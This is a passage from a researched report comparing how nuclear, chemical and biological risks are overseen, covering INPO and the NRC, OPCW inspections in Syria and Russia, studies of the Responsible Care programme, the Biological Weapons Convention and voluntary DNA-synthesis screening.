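These numbers measure routine performance better than the danger of a catastrophe. A plant that rarely breaks down is probably well managed, which should also make a meltdown less likely, but a reactor with an excellent output record may still have a seawall that is too low. The accident record is too short to show whether the danger has fallen. In 1985 an NRC commissioner said the agency put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50%. American plants have now gone 40 years without one. If the risk had stayed constant, the chance of that would have been 25% (0.5 × 0.5), so the record is encouraging but could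 plausibly be luck.

INPO's share of the credit is even harder to estimate. All American operators joined, so researchers have no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own oversight after Three Mile Island, creating a separate enforcement office. Operators had a commercial reason to improve as well. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a very simple scram costs about $10 million. The best evidence Camacho cites is a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which modelled INPO's effects and credited its work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. A model can separate INPO's influence from the others only by making assumptions about how each one works.

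The worldwide evidence is weaker. WANO's members reported about 6,000 safety improvements after Fukushima, but that count doesn't measure how much risk each one removed. Better evidence is that by 2013 WANO no longer had any "silent units", reactors that never reported any events. All plants have minor mishaps, so one that reports none is probably hiding them or failing to notice them.

Even so, less than a year after Fukushima, a reactor at Kori in South Korea lost all its main and backup power for 12 minutes. The station manager, who worked for a WANO member, hid this from the regulator and his own headquarters.

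### Secrecy and candour

Critics argue that private oversight gave the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an excuse to do less. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this case in the 1990s in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* The title comes from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The group counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still outstanding at 62 or more plants. It also found that the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring any change. Closing an issue can be right if research shows that the danger was small, but the long delays are harder to excuse.

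INPO and WANO reply that secrecy makes both operators and reviewers more candid. When Asmolov proposed in 2012 that WANO publish its reviews, Regaldo rejected the idea for this reason. He would not even share the results of WANO's reviews of its own offices, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is persuasive when it comes to opinions. At Peach Bottom, plant managers told INPO's evaluators that they expected their superiors to undermine them, which they would hardly have said in public. But even with confidentiality, the company's executives withheld their interviews from INPO. Confidentiality also let senior managers tell outside groups in November 1987 that things were going well, just after INPO had found serious problems.

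The case for keeping the ratings secret is weaker. INPO could release a plant's rating without revealing what engineers said in interviews, though companies would then fight harder over every rating. Some good ratings become public anyway. A 2026 announcement by the nuclear company Holtec mentions that a plant under one of its new executives had "achieved an INPO 1 rating". Companies can therefore advertise good ratings while the public never learns of the bad ones. INPO already gives NEIL, which has power over operators, access to its evaluations without publishing them, and it could share ratings with a regulator on similar terms.

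The argument has become more urgent because the NRC plans to inspect less. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, reports that an internal document seen by CNN proposed cutting the agency's annual inspection hours by 40%. The inspectors stationed permanently at each plant would stay. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has defended the reductions by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and considers INPO's reviews far more intrusive than his own agency's. He may be right about the reviews, but an NRC employee told Nilsen that federal inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed, and INPO cannot order a reactor to close.

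INPO may also cover less of the industry in future. Of nine companies in a federal programme for new kinds of reactor, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Aalo is therefore waiting for the NRC, which is itself relying on INPO. Insurers may determine whether such companies commit, because they consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

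## How do treaty inspectors and an industry programme compare in chemicals?

Unlike INPO, Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety programme, attracted only some companies, so researchers can compare members with non-members. Chemical plants also have treaty inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A company that makes phosgene, a raw material for plastics that armies used as a poison gas in the First World War, may deal with both. OPCW inspectors check that the phosgene is not going into weapons, while Responsible Care's codes cover leaks, accidents and pollution.

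### Declarations and inspections

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its relevant chemicals and plants every year. The declarations cover past activity and plans for the coming year, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1, which lists nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes weapons ingredients that have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene. States also declare many plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, because a government could convert some of these plants to weapons production.

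Inspectors then visit a selection of these sites. More than 80 member states have plants open to inspection, according to Diplomat Magazine. The OPCW used to plan 241 industry inspections a year, but cut the number during the pandemic and planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed an agreement to return to 241 in 2027, or about three for each country with eligible plants. Like routine nuclear inspections, these visits can reassure neighbouring countries but are unlikely to uncover a secret programme.

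Under the Convention, members who suspect a secret programme can request a challenge inspection, which can reach undeclared sites, but none has ever done so. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records no requests since 1997 for either a challenge inspection or the treaty's formal investigation of alleged use. Members have preferred improvised missions, which the OPCW has sent to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. A member considering a challenge may fear that the inspection will find nothing, reveal its intelligence sources or provoke a challenge in return.

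Many governments are also unprepared to receive inspectors at short notice. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named the points of entry that the treaty requires. Another 29 gave inspectors visas valid for a year or less instead of two years, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies they could use. A state could use any of these gaps to delay a search.

The treaty's members can suspend an offender's rights, refer it to the United Nations, or recommend collective measures, such as limits on chemical exports to it. They first suspended a state's rights only in 2021 and first recommended collective measures only in 2023, both times against Syria.

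### Destroying the declared stockpiles

The OPCW's clearest success is the destruction of the chemical weapons that states declared. The declared total was 72,304 tonnes in August 2025, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a guide for student conferences. Russia declared the most, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in September 2017. The United States destroyed the last of its nearly 28,000 tonnes on 7 July 2023, which completed the destruction of all stockpiles declared by then. OPCW inspectors monitored the work on site.

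Both countries missed the treaty's final deadline of April 2012 by years. The other members let them continue under closer reporting and imposed no penalty. This was probably sensible, because both governments were destroying their weapons and a penalty would not have made the work faster or safer. The destruction of these two stockpiles is therefore weak evidence of how well the OPCW can compel a government to give up weapons it wants to keep.

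### Syria joins under threat

Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when, on 21 August 2013, its forces fired rockets filled with sarin at Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) puts the dead at more than 1,400. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for President Bashar al-Assad to give up his chemical weapons. Syria joined the Convention. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council set the terms for destroying the weapons, and the Security Council backed those terms in Resolution 2118. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) is one of the monthly reports that the two decisions still require.

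Syria declared 26 locations and had shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals by mid-2014, a considerable achievement during a civil war. As in Iraq in 1991, inspectors had the agreement of the Security Council's permanent members and were backed by a threat of force.

However, the declaration was incomplete. By 2021 Syria had amended it 17 times and 20 issues were still open, according to al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), a post on a Middle East blog. The post describes how little inspectors could do about evasive answers. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit a declared former production site and destroyed two gas cylinders, which were crucial evidence about a suspected chlorine attack. The OPCW sent three letters asking for more information about the damage and received no reply.

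### Naming the attackers

Chemical attacks continued after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many involved chlorine, which states may own for its many ordinary uses but may not use as a weapon. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but the mission had no mandate to identify who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council therefore created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed Assad's government for several attacks, including the use of sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for others. In October and November 2017 Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the investigation, which then ended.

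On 7 April 2018 an attack on the town of Douma killed dozens of people. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week later. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have demanded a challenge inspection instead. A search might have produced evidence that more governments accepted. But Syria had spent years evading questions about its chemical weapons declaration, and could have moved material before a team arrived.

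That June, OPCW members got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 at a special session to have the organisation's own staff identify attackers in Syria. No member has a veto in the OPCW's conference, which can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame. The objection has some merit, since the Convention does not mention a team of this kind and the states that voted against it had not agreed to one. The members in favour could answer that a ban on chemical weapons means little if nobody may establish who has used them.

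The new Investigation and Identification Team names a culprit when it has "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal court requires. In its first report, in April 2020, it found that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind those attacks, disclose any other weapons it still had, and correct its original declaration. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, reports that Syria did none of these.

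In April 2021, OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation. No member had received this penalty before. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the suspension as largely symbolic. Assad's government could seldom have won the votes it missed, and it kept its remaining weapons.

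In November 2023, the members went further and adopted a proposal by 48 countries asking every member to prevent transfers to Syria of certain chemical ingredients, equipment and technology (OPCW, 2023). Daily Journal reported 69 votes in favour, 10 against and 45 abstentions. Support was lower than in 2021, when the members suspended Syria's rights, perhaps because an export ban, unlike the suspension, could cost other members some trade.

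### Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025), then Director-General Fernando Arias described the preceding period as 11 years of obstruction. The new government let inspectors in, and they soon confirmed how much Assad had hidden. More than 100 undeclared locations may have been involved in the programme, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). By March 2026 inspectors had visited 20 of them and received more than 50,000 pages of documents. They had resolved only seven of the 26 issues raised about Syria's declarations since 2014.

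Better access also helped the team that identifies attackers. In January 2026 it concluded that an air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. This was the seventh incident the team had investigated, and it has blamed Assad's forces for six and Islamic State for one.

Cooperation has been imperfect. Former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW advised the new government to keep them where they were. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said someone had removed them on Christmas Eve and a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found parts there that may have come from gas cylinders. Syria promised to investigate. Disorganisation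 may explain the removal, but the inspectors still lost evidence they had known about for months.

In May inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights, a decision AP (2026) described as a reward for cooperation. Qatar had proposed it after long consultations, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor, told the members' annual conference in November that a team had just found more equipment probably connected with chemical weapons. The Syrian delegation asked there for a timetable to finish the work and end the remaining special measures, according to Arab News' *Syria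 outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

The Council lifted Syria's suspension without waiting for it to answer more of the old questions. The people now in power had fought Assad, and they had asked for help because they lacked the money and expertise to finish alone. The suspension had not swayed Assad's government, which was fighting for survival. The new government wanted international acceptance, so lifting the suspension was valuable to it.

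Syria's case also shows an advantage of a body that cannot expel its members. Syria remained bound by the Convention throughout its suspension, so when the government changed, inspectors could return without a new treaty.

### The accusations against Russia

Less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies involvement. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but the organisation had no mandate to name the poisoner.

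The OPCW still has no system for identifying attackers outside Syria. In his March 2026 statement, Arias explained that the 2018 decision covered that country alone, and that members would have to decide case by case to create a system elsewhere. This matters most in Ukraine. OPCW teams have reported on three visits there, and several of the battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas that police may use against rioters but that the Convention forbids soldiers to use as a method of warfare. The reports do not establish who used it. Russia says the reports have no real basis and that a request for technical assistance does not permit an investigation, according to TASS, its state news agency. Russia has also made accusations against Ukraine, and in July 2025 it asked for a similar visit. Eight months later, the OPCW was still discussing legal and technical questions about that request.

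In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine. This poison occurs naturally in a South American frog, and chemists can also make it. Arias replied that using any toxic chemical to kill someone breaks the Convention, whatever its source, but left the next step to the member states.

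Member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have one modest penalty that needs neither proof nor a formal finding. They can decline to re-elect a country to the Executive Council, as they did with Russia in November 2023. Russia lost its vote there without having its rights suspended, but it could still veto any sanctions in the UN Security Council.

### What Responsible Care asked of companies

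The American chemical industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988. The gas leak at Bhopal four years earlier had killed thousands of people, and Americans blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the programme to test whether peer pressure and shared values can control companies that face no formal penalties.

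Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required activity rather than results, so a company had to work on continuing reductions in waste, for example, but could choose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a campaign to save office paper might qualify. Each company assessed its own progress once a year in a report signed by its chief executive, and nobody outside the company had to check it.

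The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This leniency was partly due to American competition law, which often limits the penalties companies can jointly impose.

Industry associations elsewhere copied the programme, and it eventually reached about 60 countries. Its strictness varied, and *Voluntary Codes*, a Canadian book on private rules, notes that many national associations did not make participation a condition of membership.

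### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox could test the programme because American law has made factories report their toxic emissions since 1987. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Adding up pounds of different chemicals would have been misleading, so they weighted each one by its danger:

weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

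The reportable quantity is the size of spill that triggers emergency rules. It is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its industry sector and number of employees. They classed a plant as dirtier than its peers if it emitted more than predicted.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join the programme. In the main comparison, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that membership hid poor performance by making careful and careless companies look alike to the public. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Members improved at the same pace before and after 1990, while non-members improved faster after 1990, possibly because campaigners had turned their attention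 to them.

The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each plant only with itself over time. That method removes permanent differences between plants, but its estimate of the programme's effect relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. The safest reading is that membership did not speed up improvement. King and Lenox also warn that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

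Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the problem that companies chose whether to join the programme. If struggling companies join to get help, their poor results do not prove that the programme failed. They therefore looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses the chemical company Dow as an example. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. Because that pressure gives no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, any change there is more likely to come from membership.

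The published study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The estimate assumes that events at one plant do not affect another. If Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the effect to Responsible Care. But neither this study nor King and Lenox's found any sign that the early programme reduced pollution.

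### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. It counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. Membership reduced these by an estimated 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%. For accidents connected with chemical processes or breaches of the programme's codes, the estimated reduction was 5.75 per 100 plants, or 85.9%.

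These figures are less certain than they look. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the study, shows that member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The estimated benefit comes from a model of how many accidents members would have had without the programme. Members had about 126 accidents over the period, and the main estimate implies that Responsible Care prevented about 237 more, so that without it they would have had nearly three times as many. That estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and the estimated fall in fatal accidents was not significant at all.

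The model also relies on a legal requirement that made some companies more likely to join Responsible Care. Companies whose emissions included many hazardous air pollutants had to install cleaner technology by law, so the programme's pollution code cost them little extra. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that this requirement had no direct effect on safety, since equipment that cleans exhaust gases does not prevent explosions. But a company that refits a plant for cleaner air might also make it safer, which would exaggerate the programme's benefit. A simpler method, which matched member plants with non-member plants similar in size, risk and other characteristics, estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 52 over the period. This estimate is easier to believe, although matching cannot correct for differences that nobody measured.

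If both results are roughly right, the most likely reason is that accidents hurt the company. Preventing them reduces its insurance and legal costs, and much of the work is getting managers to focus on safety, which costs little. Workers also have an interest in preventing accidents. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not limit some of the emissions, so a company could save money by doing nothing. Responsible Care seems to have encouraged companies to do what was already in their interest, with little power to make them do more. The US commission on the 2010 BP oil spill had recommended it as a model for offshore drilling before anyone had tested its effect on accidents.

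### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the programme was losing its purpose as the law caught up with it. Only 25% of its requirements went beyond the law, down from 87% in 1988, according to Quality Digest. The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided after a heated debate to require outside certification. King and Lenox, two academics using public data, had put pressure on the association that its own members had not. Their study contributed to the change, according to a government report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

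Certification began in 2005, and every member had to pass its first audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in a draft paper, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, that accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and plants to check that it has a system for setting goals and reviewing progress. The certificate does not require a particular level of emissions.

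That may be why researchers have found so little effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions before and after the change at 821 plants, inside and outside the programme, between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification made no detectable difference. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant change in the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years, though serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Neither study contradicts the earlier finding on safety, because both measure what audits added to the programme, not what it achieved without them.

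### Weapons inspectors and a safety programme

The OPCW has much stronger inspection rights than Responsible Care. A chemical company cannot choose its treaty inspectors or keep them out by leaving an association. Yet outsiders can judge Responsible Care's results more easily, because American law requires plants to publish their emissions. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states mark their declarations as confidential, so independent researchers could not study OPCW industry inspections in the same way.

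Neither body has punished members often. The OPCW has suspended one state's rights in 29 years. The American association had expelled nobody for breaking the codes as of a 2013 draft paper by Vidovic and colleagues. When Syria ignored the OPCW's members, they made their penalty harsher, and they could ask governments to restrict Syria's trade. The chemical companies added audits to their programme but did not make the threat of expulsion more credible.

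The two differ even more in coverage. Only four states remain outside the Convention. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed it, and Israel signed but did not ratify it. In 1996, Responsible Care's roughly 160 American members produced most of the industry's output but owned only about a third of its plants, and the association had no authority over the others.

Neither body could have done the other's work. An association of chemical companies could not have entered Assad's military bases or asked governments to cut off his supplies. OPCW inspectors would have had no reason to act at Bhopal, where a company was lawfully making pesticide in a dangerous plant.

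## Who oversees biology, where the treaty has no inspectors?

No organisation like the OPCW exists for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. It has 189 member states, but they never agreed on an inspectorate. DNA companies and a small foundation now provide part of the missing oversight, mainly by trying to keep dangerous genetic sequences from people who might misuse them.

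### What the Convention bans

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), their other main duties are to destroy any such weapons they hold or turn them to peaceful use, to refuse to help anyone else get them, and to prevent the banned activities on their own territory. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

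A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Russia tried both in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The consultations did not settle the dispute. Russia's complaint to the Council was the first by any state under the treaty, and in November the Council rejected an investigation, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. Few governments believed the accusation, but a permanent member would have vetoed an investigation even if the accusation against it had been well founded.

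Members are also supposed to submit a report each year on their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. As of September 2025, the highest number to do so in any year was 113, and nobody has the job of checking the reports.

The treaty's only permanent staff work in its Implementation Support Unit, a Geneva office that arranges meetings and collects the reports. The unit is approved for four people, though the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) names five officers and an intern who served at that meeting. BWPP's *WG discussions on organizational, institutional and financial arrangements* (2023) explains that the unit closes unless each Review Conference, held every five years, renews it. The budget figures in the table come from Revill (2023) in *Verifying the BWC*, a guide from the UN's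 disarmament research institute.

| Organisation | Yearly budget | Share for verification |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA (2022) | $417.1 million | $164.3 million |
| OPCW (2023) | $81.2 million | $32.4 million |
| Biological Weapons Convention, meetings and support unit (2023) | $2.1 million | None |

Outside the treaty, any UN member has been able since the late 1980s to ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. He does not need the Security Council's permission. He has no standing inspectorate and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate. Investigators used this power in Syria in 2013 and confirmed a sarin attack at Ghouta, but nobody has yet used it to investigate a biological attack. The power covers only the use of weapons, so it does not allow investigators to inspect a laboratory that is making one.

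### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Convention, served as one of its three depositaries, and broke it from the beginning. In the early 1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines, as cover for much of its weapons work. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases for military use. American officials had good reason to be suspicious after the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, but they had no right under the treaty to inspect the site.

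Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which the treaty had no inspectors to investigate. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. After negotiations, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They left convinced that he had told the truth, though their hosts denied his account. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed that September to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

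A programme of that size would have been hard to hide from inspectors with a right of entry. But the 1991 visitors did get in, and their hosts kept denying everything. As in Iran and Syria, access let outsiders learn about the programme, but they could not force the government to admit to it or close a laboratory.

### The inspectorate that states rejected

The Soviet revelations persuaded many governments that the treaty needed verification. In the early 1990s a group of government experts examined 21 possible measures, from surveys of scientific publications to interviews at laboratories, and concluded that some could strengthen the treaty if used together. Diplomats then began negotiating a binding protocol. They had in mind an organisation of about 250 people that would carry out roughly 100 visits and inspections a year. Revill puts its expected cost at $30 million a year, or $53 million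 adjusted for inflation, which is less than the OPCW spends.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets about biological defence and commercial research. That December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. Several delegations wanted to carry on. CBW Events (2025), one of the researcher Richard Guthrie's daily reports from treaty meetings, notes that they could have done so if the group had not needed consensus.

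The American doubts about detection were reasonable. A nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, but a bioweapons maker can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample. Revill cites a 2023 count of 51 laboratories working at the highest level of biological containment, about half of them smaller than a tennis court, and thousands of ordinary laboratories have equipment that a weapons programme could use. Inspectors making a hundred visits a year would probably have missed a small, well-disguised programme.

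But that is also true of routine chemical inspections, and few governments want to abolish those. The protocol would have given inspectors a lawful way into a suspicious site and given honest states a way to answer an accusation. Without it, governments have to rely on intelligence services, defectors and one another's assurances.

### Five working days left

Verification stayed off the formal agenda for two decades. In 2022 the members set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, including on compliance and verification. In 2024 the United States, which had blocked the protocol, proposed a permanent organisation that would cost about €41 million a year, around half as much as the OPCW. According to CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024), the United States also wanted compulsory "familiarization visits" to biodefence sites and the most secure laboratories, possibly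 in place of routine verification visits. Kazakhstan has proposed an international agency for biological security. Russia said it could support one that reported to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, but other delegations objected to that condition.

The working group decides by consensus, so one delegation can block its draft report even though most delegations broadly support it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two that have raised objections in recent sessions. The members' annual meeting can be blocked in the same way. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that the December 2025 meeting was due to last three days but closed on the first, after Russia raised procedural objections. The 119 delegations attending could not adopt even a programme of work.

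By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But each agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. The group holds its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic but warned that the process "risks imploding" without a deal.

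Even agreement on the draft would not create an inspectorate. The draft provides for one new mechanism to review scientific developments and another to support cooperation, and it sets out what further talks on verification might cover. The treaty's members would consider it at their next Review Conference in 2027. Creating an inspectorate would take new negotiations after that, and Iran and Russia could block those too.

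In the treaty's defence, Guthrie points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared 50 years ago. The legal ban and the disgust behind it are probably part of the reason. The weapons are also slow and unpredictable and can infect the side that uses them, which may have limited their spread too. These drawbacks deter generals more than they would deter a terrorist group.

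### DNA companies write their own rules

The treaty binds governments, but someone who wants to build a virus can start by ordering DNA from a private company. Researchers routinely buy synthetic DNA online by sending a supplier a text file of the sequence they want. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), the attention that followed led to two lasting results, one of which was a private body.

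Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009: Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GeneArt, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies. They adopted a common five-part protocol for screening sequences, screening customers, keeping records, refusing and reporting orders, and obeying the law. Each member compares the complete sequence of every order with a database of regulated pathogens that the consortium developed, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. If an order matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the planned use before deciding whether to make the DNA. In 2017 the members agreed never to make a sequence whose closest match is the smallpox virus.

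Estimates of the consortium's reach are high but vague. When the consortium began, the trade magazine GEN reported that its five founders made 80% of all synthesised genes. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* later put the consortium's share of the industry at roughly 80%, while AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) more cautiously gives it as most of the world's capacity. None of these figures measures how many companies do not screen, because the 23 members could make most of the world's synthetic genes and still leave dozens of small suppliers outside the consortium.

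The consortium cannot visit those outsiders, fine them or stop their sales, and many of their customers care more about price and delivery than about biosecurity. It also has little control over its members. Gammack calls the system useful but "largely an honor system". EBRC notes that a company must show it can screen before it joins, but faces no test afterwards. A member could therefore pass once and let its screening decline for years. *Testing Sequence Screening*, a workshop report, describes the two sets of sequences behind the entrance test as significantly out of date.

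### How well does voluntary screening work?

There is little published evidence on screening, and most of it is discouraging. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, tested 38 suppliers by ordering harmless fragments of a dangerous virus, and 36 sent them. The researchers had designed the orders to be hard to detect, so the result better reflects how screening performs against a determined attacker than how it performs in everyday use. It is still a poor result, because determined attackers are the people it is most important to stop.

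Screening is still incomplete, judging by the goals its advocates have set. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or desktop DNA printers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

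No known attack has used DNA from a commercial supplier. This is weak evidence that screening works, because biological attacks are very rare. Screening probably stops careless or unskilled people, and it leaves a record that investigators can follow. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many people it has deterred.

### A small foundation in Geneva

Unlike the consortium, which serves its member companies, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) is meant to serve everyone. It began as a proposal by Margaret Hamburg, Jaime Yassif and Hayley Severance of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the legal scholar R. Alta Charo. NTI's *New International Biosecurity Organization Launched to Safeguard Bioscience* presents it as an independent organisation that would let innovation flourish safely. Its premise was that governments had failed to provide adequate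 oversight.

IBBIS became a Swiss foundation headquartered in Geneva. StiftungSchweiz's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) Foundation* lists the foundation's registered purpose as protecting science and reducing the risk of catastrophe from deliberate or accidental misuse of biology. A Swiss foundation has a board but no members or owners, so nobody outside can vote its leaders out. A public authority checks that it spends its money on its stated purpose.

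IBBIS says it has between two and ten employees, and its 2026 appeal showed that even its main tool depends on further donations. That tool, Commec, is free, open-source software that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences. It removes one excuse for not screening, since a new supplier no longer has to build or buy a system. But the supplier must still pay staff to follow up the warnings, and it loses the income from orders it refuses.

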